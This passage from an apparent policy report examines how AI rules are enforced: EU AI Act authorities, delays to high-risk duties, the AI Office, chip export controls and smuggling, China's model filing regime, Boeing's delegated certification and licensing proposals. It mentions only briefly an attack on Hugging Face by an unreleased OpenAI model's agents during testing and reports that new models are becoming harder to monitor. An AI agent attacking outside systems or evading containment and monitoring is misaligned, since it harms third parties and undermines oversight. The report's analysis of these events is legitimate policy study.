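The states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. A month after the deadline, the Commission's official list included only seven states: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Board, where the states coordinate their work, postponed a meeting because most of its members were late in naming their authorities.

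By March 2026 one more state, Italy, had joined the list. *Ευρώπη* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that in November the Commission confirmed that six states still had no authority and ten had made only provisional choices. That left 11 with final decisions, 15 months after the deadline.

| Date | Result of the count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 of 27 states listed | Commission's list of contact points |
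| March 2026 | 8 listed | Same list |
| June 2026 | 9 had named both kinds of authority, 12 had made partial progress, 6 had named none | Future of Life Institute's review of national laws and announcements |
| November 2026 | 11 final, 10 provisional, 6 none | Commission's confirmation |

The official list includes provisional choices. In spring 2026 it still marked Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption. All three were among the original seven, so at most four of the seven had final decisions in September 2025. The list also left out Denmark, even though the Danish law naming its authorities took effect on the day of the deadline. The Future of Life Institute lists Hungary as having named its authorities by decree, but the Commission's November count includes it among the six states with none.

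None of these counts measures whether the authorities have enough staff. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found that most of the states it surveyed with proposed or named authorities would divide enforcement among several bodies. Ireland named 15 existing bodies and a Dutch draft law proposes ten, while Cyprus gave the work to one commissioner. Dividing the work can make sense because existing agencies have relevant expertise, as a medicines agency does with medical products. But if a country can hire only 20 AI specialists, 15 bodies would have little more than one each.

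The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that names no authority, and the EU's highest court can eventually impose financial penalties. Agence Europe reports that the Commission opened such cases against 18 states that had failed to appoint a body to carry out the Data Governance Act, an earlier EU law on data sharing. In November 2026 the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky asked the Commission to do the same for the AI Act.

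By then the Commission had been hearing similar demands for over a year. In September 2025, 31 civil society groups complained in EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025) that states were missing deadlines while the Commission encouraged them. It is awkward for the Commission to insist on deadlines, since it missed its own for guidance on high-risk systems.

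### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The technical standards meant to define terms such as "appropriate" accuracy were late too. Under the Act, a company that follows one of these harmonised standards is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish by April 2025, which would have given companies over a year to prepare for the main high-risk duties, due to apply in August 2026. The standards bodies missed that deadline, so many companies faced having to certify their products before they knew what the standards would require.

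In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. It would have started the high-risk duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or on a final date if that came first. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, six days before the main high-risk duties were originally due to begin. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* gives the new dates.

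| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as admissions and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The case for postponing was fairly strong. Without a standard, a company can spend heavily on tests that a later standard makes useless, and small companies can least afford that loss. Authorities would also have struggled to enforce the rules consistently, since each of the 27 countries could have interpreted "appropriate" accuracy differently. Companies might have responded by producing a lot of documentation that didn't make their products safer.

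Many of the high-risk duties don't need a technical standard. A company can keep records, name a person to oversee the system, register it and report serious accidents without an agreed measure of accuracy. The EU could have started these duties on time and postponed only the ones that depended on standards. It separated duties elsewhere in the Act. The main rules on labelling AI content began on schedule in August 2026, and only generative systems already on the market got until December to add machine-readable marks.

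Postponement can also have a permanent effect, because it lets more products qualify for the exemption for older systems. An admissions product launched in early 2027 may now never have to meet the high-risk rules, which would have applied to it under the old timetable.

Companies may also learn to wait for the next postponement. A company that considers only money will put off preparing if

q × S > (1 − q) × P

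where q is the chance of another postponement, S is what the company saves by waiting if the date moves, and P is what it expects to lose if the date holds and it isn't ready. Suppose S is €50,000 and P is €150,000. The company will wait only if it thinks another postponement is more than 75% likely. If its country has no working authority and P is only €15,000, it will wait if the chance is above 23%. (These figures are invented too.) States that name their authorities late therefore make companies less likely to prepare, and unprepared companies have a reason to lobby for more time.

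Fixed dates remove an incentive to delay the standards, because under the Commission's original proposal, slow work on them could have postponed the duties automatically. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will hear the same arguments for delay again.

### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. New York City's consumer protection department plans to hire about twice as many, though it also enforces many other laws.

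The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal questions to developers. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

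Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, so the second group was relatively easy to find. The AI Office will have a harder time with the safety questions, because it has to judge whether the answers are true. It can fine a company for a misleading answer, but it has to detect the problem first. If the answers aren't good enough, it can take further steps, which in serious cases include restricting the model's availability in the EU.

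In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three nonprofits and several researchers and MEPs urged the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as training compute and test results, since the strictest duties depend on what developers declare.

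Four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office won't use its stronger powers. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. Such an order could cost a company more than a fine if the company had to stop using a system until it could prove compliance.

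The AI Office can also enforce less than its powers suggest. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear how enforcement would apply to the Hugging Face attack, according to a *New York Times* article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The article put the AI safety unit's staff at about 40. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

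Political pressure could be a bigger obstacle than staffing, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) says that the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 while the US was threatening tariffs. It adds that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, personally directed the delay of a fine against Google in early 2026. These cases concerned competition in digital markets, but the Commission also enforces the AI Act. The paper also reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, and that the five largest American platforms averaged more than one meeting a day with the Commission.

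Zenner advises Axel Voss, a German MEP who has also criticised the enforcement of the AI Act, so their complaints aren't independent. Zenner and Koomen propose a separate agency, created under the EU budget that starts in 2028, that could investigate and fine very large services and developers of general-purpose models. It would be further from trade negotiations, but EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can give it, and national governments tend to defend their own regulators. It would also need the same scarce specialists as the AI Office.

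### The Irish precedent

Enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, can depend heavily on one country. Since 2018, a company that operates in several member states has dealt mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main European base. This lead authority investigates and drafts a decision. Authorities in other affected countries can object to the draft, and if the authorities can't agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute.

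The rule saves companies from 27 parallel investigations. But it made the Irish Data Protection Commission the lead authority for most of the largest American technology companies, because many of them have their European headquarters in Ireland. Ireland also collects a large share of its corporation tax from a small number of multinationals, which gave critics an obvious explanation for slow cases. The commission's first GDPR fine against a large technology company was €450,000 for Twitter in December 2020, two and a half years after the law took effect.

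Zenner and Koomen write that the Irish regulator dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. The percentage comes from noyb, a privacy group that brings many cases against technology companies. It makes the regulator look worse than it should, because a complaint can end without a formal decision if the company fixes the problem and the complainant accepts the result. Irish law allows these amicable settlements, and the regulator has cited them in defending its record. It has also argued that large inquiries take time because it must follow fair procedures or risk losing in court.

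Ireland's regulator imposed its large fines later, fining WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, Instagram €405 million in 2022, Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. These fines are hard to reconcile with the idea that Ireland simply protected its biggest investors. The number of fines is also a poor measure of enforcement. Zenner and Koomen report that Germany issued 416 fines in 2024 and Spain 281, but hundreds of small fines can add up to less than one large one.

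The Irish regulator did the investigations, but other countries made some of its fines much larger, however. It proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and the European board told it to reconsider the amount. In the €1.2 billion case, the regulator wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but thought that adding a fine would be disproportionate. The board required it to impose one.

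Under the AI Act, national authorities can act against a risky AI system sold in their own country, wherever its provider is based, so a slow regulator in one state doesn't stop the others. If a university in Lyon used biased admissions software from a company based in Dublin, French officials wouldn't have to wait for Irish ones. But they would need the legal power to act, and in June 2026 France still had only a proposed law to name its authorities.

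Only the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so no country can attract a developer by offering lenient supervision of its models. But no other authority can step in if the AI Office is slow. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board can overrule Ireland's regulator, whereas the AI Act's board of member states mainly advises and coordinates.

### Attorneys general in the United States

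The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced AI models, so much of the enforcement falls to attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers. They enforce hundreds of laws and choose which cases to bring. In California and New York they are elected, which may encourage them to sue a famous company after a public accident, but voters are unlikely to reward them for checking its safety framework carefully.

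California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began building an AI oversight programme before SB 53 took effect. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A year later his office sued OpenAI, one of the state's most prominent employers, over the Hugging Face attack, so local economic interest doesn't always prevent enforcement. Two days after the lawsuit, the state recommended new legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026).

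New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. In much of the EU, by contrast, duties began before member states had named anyone to enforce them. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that the New York unit will lead enforcement of the act, develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise to other investigations.

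The unit's priorities also include data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. Scams produce victims and complaints every day, while the RAISE Act covers a few developers whose failures may stay hidden for months. If the unit chooses its work based on complaints, it could do a lot of useful work and still neglect the safety plans, much as Lipsky would have predicted.

State officials also have to consider whether the federal government will block or replace their laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can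 make enforcement more expensive for a state. The new Congress could replace state laws with a federal one. A federal law might strengthen enforcement if it funded a capable agency, or weaken it if it removed the states' powers and put little in their place.

Repeated changes can keep a law from being enforced at all, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and only the attorney general could enforce it. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026. By November 2025, Jenner & Block reported, another working group was considering amendments. In 2026 the legislature rewrote the act before its main duties had applied.

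The EU could justify its delay by pointing to unfinished standards that companies would need in order to comply. Colorado delayed mainly because its politicians, businesses and consumer groups couldn't agree on what the law should require. More time can settle such a dispute, but it also gives opponents more chances to weaken the law. Companies that prepared early for Colorado's original act spent money on duties that later changed, and the attorney general never had a chance to enforce that act.

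## Licences and registration: chip exports, Chinese model filing and delegated certification

Under most AI laws, a company may build and sell its product while the authority decides whether to check it. A licensing law forbids the activity until the authority permits it, so the applicant must show that it qualifies. A staff shortage at a licensing office therefore delays the developer, whereas a developer in California can release its model even if the Attorney General has too few staff to read its safety framework.

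Guha and colleagues distinguish between registration, which mainly lets officials know who is doing what, and licensing, which requires the government to review and decide first. The names can be misleading, since American pesticide "registration" involves an evaluation of costs and benefits and so works like a licence.

A licensing system still depends on the applicant's cooperation. The applicant has to give truthful information, because officials decide largely based on its application. Once it has the licence, it has to stay within the permitted use. It also has to avoid moving the activity to a place or company that doesn't need a licence.

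### American licences for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also requires licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. The aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese developers can use to build advanced AI.

BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. In January 2026 it began reviewing some applications case by case, including those for Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the change could allow exports of up to one million chips.

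These licences depend on several parties telling the truth. The exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). The Chinese importer must vet its customers and their users. American officials can question the exporter, but they have much less power over an importer's customer in China.

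### Diversion through intermediaries

A buyer that can't get a licence can have somebody else buy the chips. Typically, a company in a third country orders servers and presents itself as the user, and brokers then send them to China. The manufacturer may see only an ordinary order from a permitted customer.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder, also charged, has not pleaded guilty, and the third defendant is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut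 ties with all three.

BIS had inspected the servers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun helped fill a warehouse with "dummy" servers and made false statements to the inspecting officer. Switching on a few servers might have exposed this, but counting them would not have. If 90% of the servers in a warehouse are fake, an inspector who tests three at random has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.1³).

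Other cases involve smaller amounts. A Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in 2025, and federal authorities have arrested the owner of a California company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, which requires a licence for any American export to it. It added Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, on 23 November 2026. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the export rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client. The licensing rules rely on suppliers to ask that question themselves.

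### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The estimate combines two calculations and has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI based one estimate on known cases of diversion. Indictments and press investigations described missing or diverted chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, nearly nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. The Megaspeed figure is based on the company having imported 50,000 more chips than Nvidia had catalogued at its sites. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling.

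Estimates of total chip smuggling depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. Suppose the known cases did deliver 130,000 H100-equivalents. If they represent a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 520,000. At 10% the total is 1.3 million, and at 80% it is about 160,000. Epoch AI used a median rate of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

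The other calculation multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because both rely on press investigations and probably count some of the same chips.

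Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggling could therefore be a minor source of China's computing power or the main one:

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Approximate share of China's AI computing power |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 20% |
| 660,000 | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 57% |

Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is unusually large. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, searched trade and procurement records and found only 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 chips bought by Chinese universities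 and research institutes. It counted only chips that the documents named, so it would have missed any that smugglers described vaguely.

BIS has had few resources to investigate. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though the bureau was given far more work in 2022.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in a Malaysian data centre, and for years this appeared to be legal. BIS had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips.

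In May 2025 the Commerce Department opened another gap when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the previous administration had issued to control chip exports worldwide. Chips could then reach Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries until guidance a year later required licences. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips the subsidiaries received in between. The guidance let existing data centres keep operating.

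A new rule has restricted the renting of computing power since 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

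"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked data centres that share work. Ten unlinked data centres could therefore each rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers, 7,000 in total, without needing a licence under this provision. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers.

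"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a supplier can't simply avoid asking. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. But the data centre gets much of this information from its customers, so a Chinese company that hides its ownership of a shell company could pass every check if nobody looks further.

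National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS also maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. A court might therefore limit the rule, and companies that believed the old advice have some reason to distrust new advice.

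### Whether the chip controls still work

Smuggled chips cost more in China than the same chips do elsewhere. In one case in Epoch AI's data, chips that sold for about $50 million outside China sold for $103 million in China, and in another the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. Buyers would not pay such premiums if they could easily get the same chips legally. Even when smugglers get around it, a ban still works somewhat like a tax, because developers get fewer chips for the same money.

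China also has a small share of the world's AI computing power, at about 9% if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right. The estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world total and a third of China's. Part of China's gap with the United States would exist without export controls, because American companies have spent more on data centres.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter chip export controls, reports that the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, considers the controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress. But companies have a reason to blame their difficulties on a foreign government. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model is more convincing, because it was meant to impress potential users yet admitted that the model's knowledge was narrower, which it attributed to less training computation.

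The controls therefore seem to make computing power scarcer in China, even though a very large number of chips have still got in. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends partly on how quickly China can replace foreign chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up but still faced major bottlenecks.

### China's registration of AI services

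Since August 2023, China has required companies to file generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. China calls this registration or filing, but officials review the applications and can hold them up, so in practice companies need permission.

The company submits a safety assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. A technical document that the national standards committee issued in February 2024 sets numerical targets:

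| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

These targets are much more specific than anything in California's SB 53. But the company writes the questions, so it can train the model to handle them. The Cyberspace Administration's provincial office provides some protection against this, because it reviews the application and can test the service before passing the file to the national office.

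Many of the tests concern political content. The document's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. A company could comply fully and still learn little about whether its model might help somebody carry out a cyberattack.

An application built on a model that another company has already filed usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office. This saves officials from testing the same model repeatedly, but the application's developer can change how the model behaves through instructions or further training. Provincial offices, like European authorities, also have a conflict of interest because they belong to governments that want local AI companies to succeed.

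By the end of 2024 the national administration had registered 302 services, and provincial offices had registered another 105 applications. The national figure passed 600 in 2025. As with New York's hiring audits, there is no public count of the services that should have registered. Services that companies use only internally or offer only abroad don't need to register.

In the first stage of a national campaign in 2025, Chinese officials said they had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including apps and smaller programs inside other apps. Failure to register was one of the campaign's targets, but the total is not a count of unregistered services because it also includes products that broke other rules, such as tools for undressing people in photographs.

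Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Suspension can hurt a company more than a fine, and app stores make it easier to enforce. Apple removed many AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect in 2023.

### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

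A new type of airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA has long had too few engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

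Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Boeing had added the software to make the MAX handle like older 737s.

During development, Boeing had increased how far each activation of MCAS could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. It also found that the FAA had delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing at first, and eventually 79.

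Boeing had a financial reason to play down the MCAS software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of this deception, the FAA group deciding on training left MCAS out of its final report, and pilots' manuals didn't mention it.

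The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation, a result which the pilot found "catastrophic". Some employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

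Congress changed the delegated certification of aircraft in December 2020. The FAA now approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and assigns its own advisers to them. The law prohibits managers from interfering with these employees' work and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, with civil penalties for breaking either rule. The FAA must review critical design features itself before it can delegate their certification.

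The reform kept delegation because replacing it would have required many more federal engineers with current knowledge of aircraft design. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, since managers could still influence salaries. An AI licensing office would face the same shortage of engineers and could end up asking developers' employees to certify their employer's models.

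### Proposals to license frontier AI

Several American proposals in 2023 would have required licences for advanced AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported licensing in Senate testimony. Guha and colleagues also describe proposals to license training itself, because somebody might steal a dangerous model before its release or the developer might use it without releasing it.

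Licensing would let the government act before an accident instead of suing afterwards. Detecting violations would also matter less than it does under SB 53, since a company that refused to provide test results would get no licence. Even a developer that could easily afford SB 53's fines would care about a six-month delay in getting a licence.

Guha and colleagues doubt that officials would know what to require. A crash test imitates a common accident, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update models frequently, and a licensing office would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, has begun to let some manufacturers include planned updates in their original applications. This works better for a program that reads X-rays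 than for a general-purpose model.

The case for licensing depends heavily on how well officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and reviewers reject 60% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. They would stop six dangerous models and 18 safe ones. Four dangerous models would still get a licence, which their developers could present as proof of safety. Stopping six dangerous models could easily justify this if each might cause a catastrophe, but not if they would merely have given bad advice. (These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

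Licensing can also protect established companies. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market, and warn that expensive AI licences could exclude small developers. This concern is weaker for a licence that covers only models costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because their developers can afford to apply. But smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so a licence based on training compute would have to cover more companies over time or miss some dangerous models. Established companies may also lobby for requirements that suit them.

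Each proposal would depend on companies in different ways:

| What needs a licence | False information | Going beyond the permitted use | Moving the activity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The developer supplies many of the test results | Updates and new uses change the risk | The developer uses the model internally or releases it abroad |
| Training a model | The developer predicts what the model will be able to do | Training continues beyond the approved plan | The developer trains it in another country |
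| Running a data centre for large models | The operator relies on what customers say | A customer starts a different kind of work | Customers rent computing power abroad |
| Operating a dominant AI platform | Executives certify their own compliance | The company adds riskier services | A smaller company does the same work |

Microsoft proposed licensing data centres as well as models. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only dominant platforms, defined as companies with many users and high sales. Guha and colleagues object that the bill could have failed to cover OpenAI, whose ChatGPT started the debate, because the company was relatively obscure before releasing it.

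They also consider AI licensing especially easy to evade, because software crosses borders more easily than hardware. The smuggling estimates suggest that even hardware is hard to control. But a foreign developer that wants American customers is subject to American law, much as foreign drug makers are subject to FDA rules. Licences for release would therefore have some force abroad, except against models that anyone can download.

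The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an unreleased model, so a licence for release would not have covered it. A licence for training might have, if the licensing office had asked how OpenAI would contain its agents during tests. Asking would have helped only if OpenAI had described its monitoring accurately and someone at the office had noticed what was missing.

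## Information that does not come from the company

A licensing office that doubts a developer's description of its monitoring can ask the developer again or ask someone else. Tax authorities routinely use information from third parties. For example, employers report what they pay each worker, so a worker who understates their salary contradicts a report the authority already has.

### Denmark's tax returns

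In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) used a representative sample of Danish taxpayers to measure how much these reports matter. The tax authority thoroughly audited the 2007 returns of a randomly chosen half and audited none of the others. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the sample included 42,784 people and the audits came without warning.

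Kleven and colleagues found that taxpayers evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that a third party had also reported, but on 37% of the income that nobody else reported. This self-reported income was about 5% of the total. For every 100 kroner of income, the amounts hidden were therefore roughly

self-reported: 5 × 37% = 1.85 kroner

reported by others: 95 × 0.3% = 0.29 kroner

About 87% of the evasion came from a twentieth of the income.

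Although the authority chose whom to audit at random, people's type of income was not random. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, so third-party reports may not explain the whole difference in evasion. The auditors may also have missed some cash income, which would make the true difference larger. Still, the evasion rates differ by a factor of more than 100, and employees are unlikely to be that much more honest.

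The following year the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters that threatened an audit. Recipients declared more self-reported income, especially if the letter described the audit as certain. The similar letter to Norwegian importers, who could expect only a warning at first, had no effect.

### What suppliers, customers and victims could report

An employer's wage report is useful because the employer knows the wage and gains little by understating it. Businesses that deal with AI developers know less about what the developers do, and some have a stake in a developer's success.

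A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long. An authority could use this to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. Suppose a developer rented 3,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. The upper limit is

3,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations

which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Unless the developer used other chips as well, it can't have crossed the threshold, and the authority doesn't have to take its word for this. With 10,000 chips the limit would be 2.6 × 10²⁵. The answer would then depend on how efficiently the developer used the chips and whether it trained one model or several, and the authority would have to ask.

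A regulator that relies on reports from computing providers would need them from every provider, because a developer can split its work among several. Some developers train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider could report on them. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic but has also invested billions of dollars in it, which gives Amazon more reason to protect its customer than an employer has to help a worker hide income from the tax authority.

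Chip sellers could fill part of this gap, since they know how many chips they delivered to a developer's data centre. But a seller may know only the first buyer, as the smuggling cases show, and Google designs its own chips.

Customers know which product they bought and what they use it for. If universities had to publish the names of their admissions software, French officials could discover a vendor that had quietly decided its product wasn't high-risk. But the universities couldn't tell officials how the vendor had trained or tested the product.

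Victims can reveal accidents that a developer missed, as Hugging Face did for OpenAI. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. The form also includes questions about why the incident qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, which a company that has just found an intruder in its network will rarely be able to answer.

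Cloud providers could report just the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates, which they already record for billing, and the authority could keep the reports confidential. This would answer providers' possible objections that reporting would be expensive and would expose trade secrets, because the size of a training run can reveal a developer's plans. There would be false alarms, since weather forecasters and drug researchers also rent many chips. If, to use invented numbers, 200 customers exceeded the reporting limit and only 20 trained general-purpose models, officials would have to question 180 companies unnecessarily, which is acceptable in order to find the 20.

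### Inspections

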